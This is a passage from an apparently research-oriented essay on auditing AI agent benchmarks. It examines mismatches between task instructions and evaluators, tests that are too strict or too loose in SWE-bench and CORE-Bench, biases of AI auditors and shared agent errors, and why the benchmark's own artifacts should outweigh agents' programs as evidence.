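Those repairs also suggest that strict evaluators are harder to find than gaps in instructions. Of the 21 issues that Wang and colleagues drew from them, ten concerned the instruction and seven the evaluator. ABA's trace-informed audit identified the root cause of nine of the ten instruction issues but only three of the seven evaluator issues. These numbers are too small to establish a general difference. One evaluator issue that the audit missed was in caffe-cifar-10, where the agent builds the machine-learning software Caffe. The test was written for the build tool make and rejected valid builds that used cmake instead. As with query-optimize, the agent in the trace may not have made the choice that exposes the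 problem.

### Evaluators that contradict the instruction

In other tasks, *S* and *A* don't overlap at all. Task 12 of ScienceAgentBench asks for an ordered list of drugs "with one SMILES per line". SMILES notation represents a molecule's atoms and bonds as a string, such as CCO for ethanol. But the evaluator looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a program that writes only SMILES strings, as the instruction asks, cannot pass.

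A reference solution that passes must write the names, so it lies in *A* but outside *S*, an exception to the rule that the reference solution belongs to both sets. The benchmark's authors confirmed the defect, and all five of Tu and colleagues' auditing models identified it when they could also read an agent's program. They might not have needed the program, because the conflict is visible in the instruction and the evaluator.

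OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, discusses a task in which the agent has to write code that turns entries in a table of contents into formatted text. The instruction describes the exact spacing and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the examples fails.

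The five-developer test is easy to apply here because the second space is clearly not a matter of professional judgement. But the defect is easy to overlook, because readers hardly notice an extra space and many web pages display two spaces as one. An auditor should compare the raw text, or print each space as a visible symbol, as OpenAI does.

In both tasks, an auditor can establish the defect just by carefully comparing the instruction with the evaluator, and an agent's failed program mainly draws attention to it. The Windows task is different because its reference solution is valid and its test looks reasonable until the auditor thinks of another way to connect.

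### Anchored model judges

A model judge can also accept only one implementation, rejecting a valid answer because the agent used a different method or wording from the reference. BenchGuard labels this "judge bias", which its prompt describes as a judge "rigidly anchored to one implementation". When the five models audited BIXBench Verified-50, GPT-5.4 applied the label to seven of its 102 findings, and the other four never used it.

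Tu and colleagues describe such errors as prevalent in BIXBench, but seven findings from one model are weak evidence for that. The experts' revisions neither confirm nor refute these findings. None of the 24 issues in that list is an evaluator defect, but the experts may not have examined the judge closely.

The zeros from the other models are just as hard to interpret. The same problem can often be described as an anchored judge or as an unstated choice in the instruction, so another model could have reported the same task as having an incomplete instruction. GPT-5.4 also reported 43 evaluator problems overall, while the others reported between five and 26. The count therefore shows that GPT-5.4 was more inclined to suspect the judge, but not how many judges are anchored or whether GPT-5.4 is better at finding them.

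An auditor can submit a valid answer that differs from the reference and see whether the judge accepts it. Reading the judge's prompt can only suggest how it will behave. The auditor should repeat the test, because a model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, and one that accepts a valid answer in eight runs out of ten still wrongly rejects it in the other two.

### Valid answers marked wrong in CORE-Bench

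CORE-Bench's grading rejected some valid outputs. Each task gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent must run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and noticed grading errors. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers describe checking the answers by hand. They marked the agent's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score from 78% to 95%.

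The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives more exact percentages, which fit 35 of 45 tasks passed before the regrading and 42 of 44 afterwards. The net gain is seven passes, not eight, so either one of the eight tasks or the removed task had presumably already counted as a pass. Either way, seven or eight of the agent's ten original failures were valid answers, and only two were its own mistakes.

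Some of the errors came from the way the developers had set the acceptable range for numerical answers. They had run each task three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula is:

*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about *m* ± 5*s*

If three runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the standard deviation is 0.01 and any answer from about 0.77 to 0.87 passes. If all three give exactly 0.82, the standard deviation is 0 and only that number passes. An answer then fails if it differs even in the tenth decimal place because another computer rounds slightly differently.

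Other failures were closer to anchoring. Some instructions were vague, and the grading rejected valid interpretations of them. The agent also often solved a task with a correct technique that the developers had not expected. The eight tasks are a single total for all these causes, so they show that valid answers failed but not how many failed because of the agent's method.

The developers built the benchmark when the best agents scored about 20%, and they noticed few of these problems then. This makes sense, because most of a weak agent's failures come from programs that really are wrong. As agents improve, faulty grading can cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

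The regrading covers only one agent, and the developers seem to have rechecked only its failures. Rechecking only failures can raise a score but cannot reveal wrong answers that passed.

### Evaluators that accept wrong programs

To show that an evaluator is too loose, an auditor needs a program that passes without doing what the instruction asks, and can sometimes write one by hand. In Toolathlon's cvpr-research task, the agent must name three researchers who publish heavily at a computer-vision conference and suit a particular job seeker. The evaluator checks that one line contains "Lei Zhang" and one contains "Hongsheng Li", in either name order, but never checks the third researcher, so two correct names and a line of nonsense pass. According to a comment in the evaluator's code, the third name is not checked because the underlying statistics may be inaccurate. ABA reported this gap and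 also objected that any other Lei Zhang would pass. The human reviewer agreed only partly with ABA's finding.

In programming tasks, a wrong program may fail only on inputs that the tests leave out. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, searched for such inputs in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. They started with agents' patches that had passed the official tests and had GPT-4o write further tests for each task. If *P* is the software with the reference patch, *P*′ the software with the agent's patch and *T* the new tests, the two versions should give the same results:

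*P*(*T*) = *P*′(*T*)

Where they didn't, two of the researchers read the patches and tests and decided whether the official tests had been insufficient.

One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing values in its inputs *x* and *y*. The official test includes only data in which both have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. It passed the official test but crashed when only *x* had a missing value. The patch is clearly outside *S* because the instruction requires the function to handle missing data.

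Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 36 tasks, some of which are in both Lite and Verified. On the affected tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified were wrong. They also found faults in the parser, the part of the evaluator that reads the test log and records which tests passed. For example, it misread entries that ran over more than one line. Correcting the parser exposed 64 wrong passes in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the two repairs exposed 176 wrong passes in Lite and 169 in Verified.

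The corrections moved 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

This method needs a passing patch, so it can examine only tasks that at least one agent has solved, about three-quarters of Lite and four-fifths of Verified. It can also miss errors in those tasks, as a second study of SWE-bench Verified suggests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all the developers' test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. Both studies include the agent OpenHands, which originally scored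 53.0%. Yu and colleagues' corrections reduced its score to 51.8%, and running all the developers' existing tests reduced it to 49.2%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It identifies functions that lead to the changed code and has GPT-4o mini write tests that one patch should pass and the other should fail. It runs each test 20 times on both patches to exclude those with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

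A difference from the reference patch doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the instruction didn't specify the behaviour on which the patches differed. One of these tasks was to let users save and reload figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. The instruction doesn't mention the canvas, the object that draws the figure. After reloading, the reference patch keeps the canvas accessible, while the agent's patch sets it to None (no value).

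From the 22 clear errors, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the instructions, so better tests alone would not remove it.

The undecided patches also show that fixing a loose evaluator can make it too strict. A test that requires an accessible canvas would separate the two Matplotlib patches, but it would reject the agent's patch for breaking a rule that isn't in the instruction. Before adding a test that distinguishes a program from the reference solution, an author should find the sentence in the instruction that the program violates, or add one.

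## How can an agent's program mislead the audit?

An agent's program can bias an audit in either direction. An auditor may report a defect in a sound task after accepting the agent's reasons for a choice, or overlook a real defect in the task after finding a bug in the program. A program that matches the reference solution can also hide a defect, because the agent may have remembered the solution or made the same mistake.

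### Excusing the agent's mistake

Suppose an agent on the gene-length task computes the Spearman correlation over all six genes, gets −0.41 and fails. The agent is wrong because the instruction specifies the Pearson correlation. But the agent writes in its trace that biologists often prefer Spearman for expression data, and an auditor persuaded by this could wrongly report that the evaluator rejects a valid method. The task does have a defect, the missing filter, but the agent's argument for Spearman is not evidence of it.

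In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang found this bias in AI models that investigate failed runs. Their system, AutoTriage, has a model read an agent's trace and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. They compared three models with three kinds of access: text only, read-only access as an agent, and a sandbox where the model could run code and tests. The weaker models blamed the task too often and defended the agent with plausible arguments instead of finding the root cause.

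The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, came close to human agreement. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two judges each blame the task for 20 of 100 failures, they will agree on about 68 by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 95, *κ* is (0.95 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.84. The best version of AutoTriage reached a *κ* of 0.833, and human annotators reached 0.929 with one another.

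Kappa doesn't show whether an auditor wrongly blames the task more often than the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 failures come from defective tasks and an auditor classifies 95 correctly. If the auditor wrongly blames the task for the other five, the audit reports 25 defects, a fifth of them false. If the auditor wrongly blames the agent for all five, the audit reports 15 defects and misses a quarter of the real ones.

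The share of false reports also depends on how common defects are. If only five of the 100 failures came from defective tasks and the audit wrongly excused five agents, half the reported defects would be false. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers*, with 158 human annotations, found that defect rates differed considerably between two benchmarks.

People agree less when they have to say how an agent failed. Shi and colleagues had two panels of three annotators sort 182 failed trials into 18 kinds of agent failure, such as running out of time. Kappa was 0.66 between the panels and 0.51 between a model judge and the final human labels. The judge was also sensitive to wording, and labelled no failures as timeouts when an elaborate definition ranked timeouts above other causes. These figures suggest that a failed run often permits more than one explanation, but they don't measure how well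 anyone separates agent errors from task defects, because all the categories describe the agent's behaviour.

### Blaming the agent for the task's defect

When an agent misunderstands a badly translated instruction, it can look as if it read the instruction carelessly. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, used an automatic procedure to attribute failures to the translation, the evaluator or the agent. Fluent speakers then reviewed a sample. They confirmed 84 of the 91 failures that the procedure had attributed to the agent, but for Japanese they agreed with only 68% of the verdicts. Several of the supposed agent failures in Japanese were translation defects. The reviewers could see the automatic verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

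An auditor that has written a program for the task can make the same mistake about its own work. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests whether AI agents can find known defects in coding benchmarks. The defects come from updates in which benchmark authors acknowledged problems with their tasks. The auditing agent has to identify the acknowledged defect from the original artifacts alone.

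An auditor needs to identify the defect in a task, not just flag the task, because a maintainer needs to know what to repair. Counting flags instead of correctly identified defects overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. For example, an auditor that flagged 90 of 100 defective tasks but named the right defect in only 36 would produce a gap of that size. If only flags were counted, an auditor that flagged every task would score 100% detection even if it identified none of the defects.

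In a verification-only set-up, GPT-5.4 with Codex identified 35% to 60% of the root causes across SWE-bench and two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. That could save reviewers time on defects in a task's text, but defects in the infrastructure still needed human expertise.

When GPT-5.4 had access to the harness, the software that runs and grades submissions, it attributed faults in the benchmark to its own code. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* calls this "self-attribution anchoring". Gemini tended not to do this, and the choice of model mattered more than the design of the auditing pipeline.

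In the gene-length task, an auditor might write a program that uses all six genes, see it fail, add a filter and see it pass. The instruction permits both versions, but the auditor could easily make the mistake of concluding that the first had a bug.

AutoTriage's weaker models were biased in the agent's favor, while GPT-5.4 was biased against its own work, so a correction can't assume that all models are biased in the same direction. The difference may arise because AutoTriage's models judged another agent's work, but the experiments also used different models and tasks. In both experiments, how much running code helped depended on the model. Opus 4.6's exact recall on BIXBench was lower with agents' summaries, which also suggests that more evidence doesn't help every auditor.

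### Mistakes that programs share

An auditor might collect programs from several agents to avoid relying on one. If five agents keep the silent genes and only the reference solution drops them, the instruction looks incomplete. But the extra programs add less evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake. If their errors are independent, all three will make it one time in 1,000. If the mistake comes from a habit they share, all three could make it one time in ten.

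Engineers have long relied on independence in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority's output is used. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

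Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a "gold program", which served as the reference solution. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

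One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry. They thought none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities.

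Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million further cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For instance, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. If the radius limit is 2, these programs wrongly reject the points.

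The requirement is clear and the programs are wrong, but an auditor who saw several programs differ from the reference solution in this way might suspect the specification. The two explanations are easy to confuse, as Ron and colleagues' account shows. In their introduction, they trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but in their detailed analysis they describe the circle fault as an implementation error. They did find a real ambiguity in the specification, about comparing angles with limited precision, but it affected fewer programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment partly to ambiguous specifications, an explanation that Knight and Leveson had rejected.

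Using different companies' agents doesn't remove the problem. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs sometimes failed, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, using leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. If a question has three wrong options and models choose among them at random, this should happen a third of the time. The errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. An auditor who collects programs only from the best agents may therefore get less independent evidence than the number of programs suggests.

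Agreement among programs still has some value as evidence. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. A choice that several programs share can also expose a defect in the task. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined coding tasks with vague prompts and strict tests. Stronger models often failed because they followed conventional coding practice, while a Llama model passed some of the tasks by taking the prompt literally. In such a task, the stronger models' failures point to the defect, and the weaker model's pass could hide it. The auditor has to compare the disputed choice with the instruction, because counting the programs that made it can't show whether they share a mistake or the task is defective.

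### Memorised solutions

A program that matches the reference solution is little evidence that the instruction was sufficient if the agent saw the solution during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", that the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

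An auditor who compared only the reference solution and the agent's program would see the same parameter in both and might judge the instruction sufficient. The trace shows that the agent got the information from somewhere other than the instruction. In other cases, an agent may draw on memory without saying so in its trace, so the absence of such a remark doesn't prove that the agent worked out the answer.

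OpenAI tested three models for this kind of memory: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5, which had the task's description, reference patch and tests, questioned each model over 15 turns. In cases that looked like strong evidence of memory, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini produced details of its problem statement and reference patch, including line numbers.

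Those tests show what models can recall when probed, but not how often memory shapes an ordinary attempt. GPT-5.2's results are closer to the auditor's problem. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, though some of the 31 solutions could be lucky guesses.

A match with the reference solution is most suspicious when the detail is arbitrary. Many biologists would drop silent genes without being asked, so an agent that does so may be following convention. An agent that keeps exactly 100 principal components in bix-27-q5 without being told to may have seen the solution, unless 100 is a common default. In either case, the auditor has to check whether the instruction supplies the detail.

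### Auditing only the tasks that agents fail

Audits often start with tasks that agents fail, because reviewers have limited time and overly strict tests can fail correct programs. OpenAI chose 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they reported. The reviewers found material problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

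| Problem | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests: require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests: require functions that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The narrow example comes from the code checker pylint. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests begin. The wide example comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The developers' original change fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

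The figure of 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. If *q* is the share of defective tasks among the other 362, the rate for the whole benchmark is:

0.276 × 0.594 + 0.724 × *q*

The benchmark's overall defect rate would be 16.4% if none of the other tasks were defective, and 23.6% if a tenth of them were. OpenAI describes its sample clearly, but a reader who remembers only the headline percentage could conclude that most of the benchmark is defective.

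ABA's static audit of all 500 tasks found major issues in 21 and only minor issues in another 36, or 11.4% altogether. That is lower than the minimum implied by OpenAI's audit, so ABA must have missed some of the problems OpenAI found or judged them less severely.

*RTL-BenchMT* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for writing hardware-design code, also examined tasks that every tested model kept failing. It reports that about 10% of the tasks in each benchmark are ambiguous. Such a sample would exclude any ambiguous task that even one model solved reliably.

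An audit that starts from failures can find tests that are too narrow or too wide, since both reject valid work, but it will tend to miss tests that accept wrong work. *Veritas* (2026) looked for both problems by running candidate solutions through the official evaluators of six benchmarks, and most of the confirmed defects were evaluators that were too lenient. In τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents, 57 of 146 tasks had this weakness. In 33 of them, the evaluator rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a nearly correct result. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

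The method may partly explain why lenient evaluators were the most common problem, because a deliberately flawed solution can show only that a test is too loose. Even so, an audit that examined only failures could have missed many of these tasks.

Memorisation makes the sampling problem worse, because a model that has memorised the solution can pass a defective task, which then drops off the list of failures. OpenAI selected its sample with o3, an older model. If OpenAI had selected tasks that GPT-5.2 failed, it might have left out some of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

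### Does an agent's failure sway the auditor?

ABA's trace-informed auditor has access to the agent's pass or fail result, and its prompt begins with the question of whether "failures (or even passes) reveal issues in the benchmark itself". Wang and colleagues found that this auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which is evidence against the simplest objection, that its findings merely follow the test result. Their check doesn't measure how much a failure influences the auditor. The invented counts below would satisfy the check and still be consistent with a strong influence.

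| | Flagged among 50 passed tasks | Flagged among 50 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Static audit | 5 | 10 |
| Trace-informed audit | 6 | 20 |

The trace-informed audit flags more passed tasks than the static one, but ten of its 11 additional flags are on failed tasks. The auditor might have treated failure as a reason to suspect the task, or the traces might have revealed real defects that caused the failures. The counts fit either explanation, because defective tasks make agents fail more often.

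To separate the two explanations, researchers could show an auditor the same program and trace with the true result, with no result and with a false one. They would have to remove test logs and any remarks by the agent that reveal the result. If the auditor reported more defects when it believed the agent had failed, the difference would measure the bias. The same experiment could show whether a pass makes an auditor overlook defects. Reviewers who didn't know the result could then check whether the additional findings were correct, because an auditor that searches harder after a failure may also find more real defects.

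## Why do the benchmark's own artifacts come first?

An agent's program can mislead an auditor, so an audit needs a rule about how much weight to give it. BenchGuard's prompt makes the benchmark's artifacts "the primary source of truth" and allows the auditing model to use an agent's program only to expose problems in those artifacts. Tu and colleagues follow the same order in BenchGuard's task format, which requires an instruction and an evaluator for every task, recommends a reference solution, and makes agents' results optional.

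### Reasons for the rule

An audit is about what a benchmark asks for and what it scores, neither of which depends on any particular agent. Under the rubric of Wang and colleagues, a finding is a gap between the instruction and what the tests require. In the Terminal-Bench task sam-cell-seg, the instruction describes a program with positional arguments, which are identified by their place in the command, but the tests supply them as named options. This mismatch exists whether an agent's program passes by accepting both forms or fails by following the instruction literally.

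A contradiction between two of the benchmark's files is also easy to check, because anyone who has the files can read the two conflicting lines without trusting the auditor or the agent. BenchGuard's confidence scores partly reflect how easy a finding is to check. The model may give a score of 0.8 or more only if a specific line contradicts a specific statement in the instruction. Scores from 0.55 to 0.79 are for clear discrepancies that take some inference to establish, and those from 0.3 to 0.54 are for suspicious patterns that an expert must verify. Tu and colleagues report that a reader can dismiss most irrelevant findings at a glance because each finding cites its evidence. An agent's program is less useful as a citation, since the next run may produce a different one.

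The last argument is that a benchmark would stop measuring agents if maintainers corrected it to match whatever agents do. Suppose eight of ten agents compute the Spearman correlation over all six genes in the gene-length task, although the instruction asks for Pearson. They get −0.41 and fail, while the other two get 1.00 and pass. If the maintainers take the majority as proof that the evaluator is too strict and also accept −0.41, the pass rate rises from 20% to 100% even though no agent has improved.

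Software testers have a similar problem with tests derived from a program's current behaviour. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, point out that such tests can catch later changes but not bugs the program already has. A benchmark fitted to today's agents would have the same weakness, and it might also fail a better agent for doing the task properly. Repairs based on the artifacts can raise or lower scores. In overfull-hbox, for example, the pass rate fell when the maintainers fixed an evaluator that had been accepting wrong outputs.

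### The deletion test

The rule suggests testing a finding by deleting the agent's program from the audit report and checking whether the finding still stands. This test is an inference, and neither BenchGuard nor ABA includes it.

A good report on the gene-length task cites the line of the reference solution that drops the silent genes and notes that the instruction mentions no filter. It then calculates that keeping those genes gives −0.33, which the evaluator rejects. The auditor may have noticed this only because of an agent's program, but the argument holds without it. A weaker report might state only that an agent kept all six genes and failed, with no evidence beyond the agent's program.

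Mughal and Bilal similarly recommend asking, for any verdict on software, what one would point to in defending that verdict. If an auditor can point only to an agent that did something else, the auditor is assuming that the agent was right.

The rule also holds for evaluator anchoring, because the auditor can replace the agent's program with another that makes the same choice. The proof depends on whether the instruction permits that choice, not on who wrote the code.

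Other defects appear only when the task runs. The Terminal-Bench task extract-moves-from-video required the agent to download a video from YouTube, but the link was unreliable, so the maintainers packaged the video with the task. A failed download in one agent's trace could have been a temporary network fault. An auditor could check by testing the link several times from the task's environment, without running an agent. If nobody can reproduce a failure, the trace is a reason to investigate further, but it is not yet enough to report a defect.

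Tu and colleagues applied a similar standard to their own results. When their five models could read agents' programs, 77 of the models' findings on the 12 defective ScienceAgentBench tasks matched no confirmed defect. Tu and colleagues classed 16 of these as strong inconsistencies, a label they reserve for contradictions between the benchmark's own artifacts that would change the answer. The 16 centre on three tasks, and nobody has confirmed them as additional defects.

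A finding can pass the deletion test and still be trivial or wrong. For example, "The instruction doesn't name a software library" needs no support from an agent's program, but leaving the library unnamed is rarely a defect. The test removes only findings that depend on an agent's choices, so the auditor still has to judge the others.

### How much each piece of evidence adds

An example with invented rates shows why a disagreement between programs deserves less weight than a line in the evaluator. Suppose 250 of 1,000 tasks are defective, which gives a prior probability of 25%, close to the 25.7% of tasks in which ABA's static audit found major issues. Suppose an agent's program disagrees with the reference solution on 80% of the defective tasks and 40% of the sound ones. The disagreement rate on sound tasks is high because agents make mistakes and many tasks have several good solutions.

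The auditor then looks for a requirement that the evaluator enforces but the instruction doesn't state. Suppose such a requirement turns up in 50% of the defective tasks and 5% of the sound ones. In a sound task, it might be a convention that every expert knows.

| Tasks that remain | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Agent's program disagrees with the reference solution | 200 | 300 | 40% |
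| The evaluator also enforces an unstated requirement | 100 | 15 | 87% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds of a defect are 1 to 3. The disagreement is twice as likely on a defective task, so it multiplies the odds by 2, and the unstated requirement multiplies them by 10:

1/3 × 2 × 10 = 20/3

Odds of 20 to 3 are a probability of 20/23, or about 87%.

If the auditor leaves out the agent's program, the factor of 2 is gone and the odds are 10 to 3, so the probability that the task is defective is still 77%. If the auditor leaves out the unstated requirement instead, that probability falls to 40%, and the task is more likely sound than defective.

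Multiplying the two factors assumes that they are independent once we know whether the task is defective. Among defective tasks, for instance, programs would have to disagree equally often whether or not the evaluator contains an unstated requirement. This is doubtful, because unstated requirements often cause the disagreement. If agents miss such requirements equally often on sound and defective tasks, a disagreement adds no evidence once the auditor has found an unstated requirement, and the probability stays at 77%. If agents usually know the conventions that make a requirement harmless, a disagreement is stronger evidence than the example assumes, and the probability could be above 87%.

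Agents tend to share mistakes, so five disagreements may provide little more evidence than one. If the same assumption of independence held, five would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and raise the probability from 25% to 91%, which is higher than the figure for an unstated requirement alone.

The prior matters too. ABA's static audit found major issues in 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. With those figures as priors, a single disagreement would give probabilities of 25% and 59%, and both pieces of evidence together would give 77% and 94%. An auditor who relied on the disagreement alone would thus be wrong about most of the coding tasks reported as defective. (These priors are themselves rough, because they count what an automated auditor reported and not what experts confirmed.)

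### Instructions, programs and tests as authorities

Making the artifacts primary doesn't settle what to do when they contradict one another. Software testers face the same difficulty, known as the test oracle problem, because they often have no reliable way to know what the right output would be. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, though benchmark authors who call the reference solution an "oracle" use the word more narrowly.

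Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Real oracles are approximations. If *D*(*a*) means that the real oracle accepts a behaviour *a* and *G*(*a*) means that the ground truth accepts it, the real oracle can have two virtues:

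- Soundness, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): everything the oracle accepts is correct.
- Completeness, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

An evaluator lacks soundness if it is too loose and completeness if it is too strict. An auditor has to work from the instruction, the reference solution and any available outside knowledge, because they cannot compare the evaluator with the ground truth directly.

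Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where they come from. Specified oracles come from formal specifications, which state the required behaviour in a precise notation. Derived oracles come from other material, such as prose documents, earlier versions of the program, or a pseudo-oracle, a second version written independently. Mughal and Bilal review 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and classify them by the authority behind the verdict. They count prose as a specification if it describes the intended behaviour. In 35 of the studies, the main authority was a specification of some kind. In 17 it was the existing code or tests, and in another 17 only what the model had learned in training.

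Both reviews concern ordinary software, but their categories fit a benchmark fairly well.

| Source | Kind of authority | What it is evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Written specification | What the agent had to do | Prose is often incomplete or ambiguous |
| Reference solution | Separate implementation | What the author intended | It may contain the author's mistakes |
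| Evaluator | Tests | What the score measures | It can repeat faults in the program behind it |
| Agent's program | Another implementation | How one reader understood the task | It may be wrong in the same way as other agents' programs |

A separate implementation is a stronger check if it is independent. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed program first and agreement among programs by the same model last. An evaluator built from the reference solution's output is not at all independent of that solution.

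Mughal and Bilal also warn against ranking artifacts by type alone, because a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested reference program. They order the kinds of authority by how well one can defend a verdict based on each, and they did not measure how often each kind is right.

### When the artifacts conflict

A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. Barr and colleagues make this point about an early system that ran a program and its formal rules on the same inputs. If the results differed, the mistake could be in the program or the rules.

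The instruction for BIXBench task bix-26-q3 is to filter genes by adjusted *p*-value, which measures statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The reference program filters only by fold change, which measures how much a gene's activity differs between two groups. Both filters are common, so the contradiction alone doesn't show which one the author intended.

When artifacts conflict, which one an auditor should go by depends on what the auditor wants to know. To judge whether an agent did what it was asked, the auditor should go by the instruction, because nothing else the agent saw described the goal. If the instruction said to filter by adjusted *p*-value, an agent that did so did its job, whatever the reference program does. To learn what a published score measured, the auditor should go by the evaluator, because it determined who passed. If its expected answer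 was based on fold change instead, it would have rewarded agents that ignored the instruction or guessed.

The reference solution is most useful for deciding how to repair the task. It is evidence of what the author meant to ask, though the author's own explanation would be better evidence. The instruction needs correcting if the author used fold change deliberately, but if it was a mistake, the author should correct the program and recompute the answer.

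The author faces the same decision in ScienceAgentBench's task 12, where the instruction requires SMILES strings but the evaluator checks for drug names. Tu and colleagues suggest changing either the evaluator to accept SMILES or the instruction to require names. Either change would make the task consistent, but only the first would test whether agents can write SMILES.

BenchGuard's default of blaming the instruction only determines how the auditor labels the conflict, so it doesn't settle this decision. Wang and colleagues' list of Terminal-Bench defects has a similar limitation. In filter-js-from-html, the instruction forbids the agent to reformat a web page, but the tests put the page through a parser that standardises its formatting. They classify this as an instruction defect, but a maintainer who thinks users want their formatting preserved might reasonably prefer to change the tests.

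An auditor also cannot settle the matter by majority. In bix-52-q6, the reference solution and the evaluator both point to a zebra finch, while the instruction asks about a jackdaw. But if the author took the evaluator's answer from the reference solution, the two are a single piece of evidence. The instruction could still be correct.

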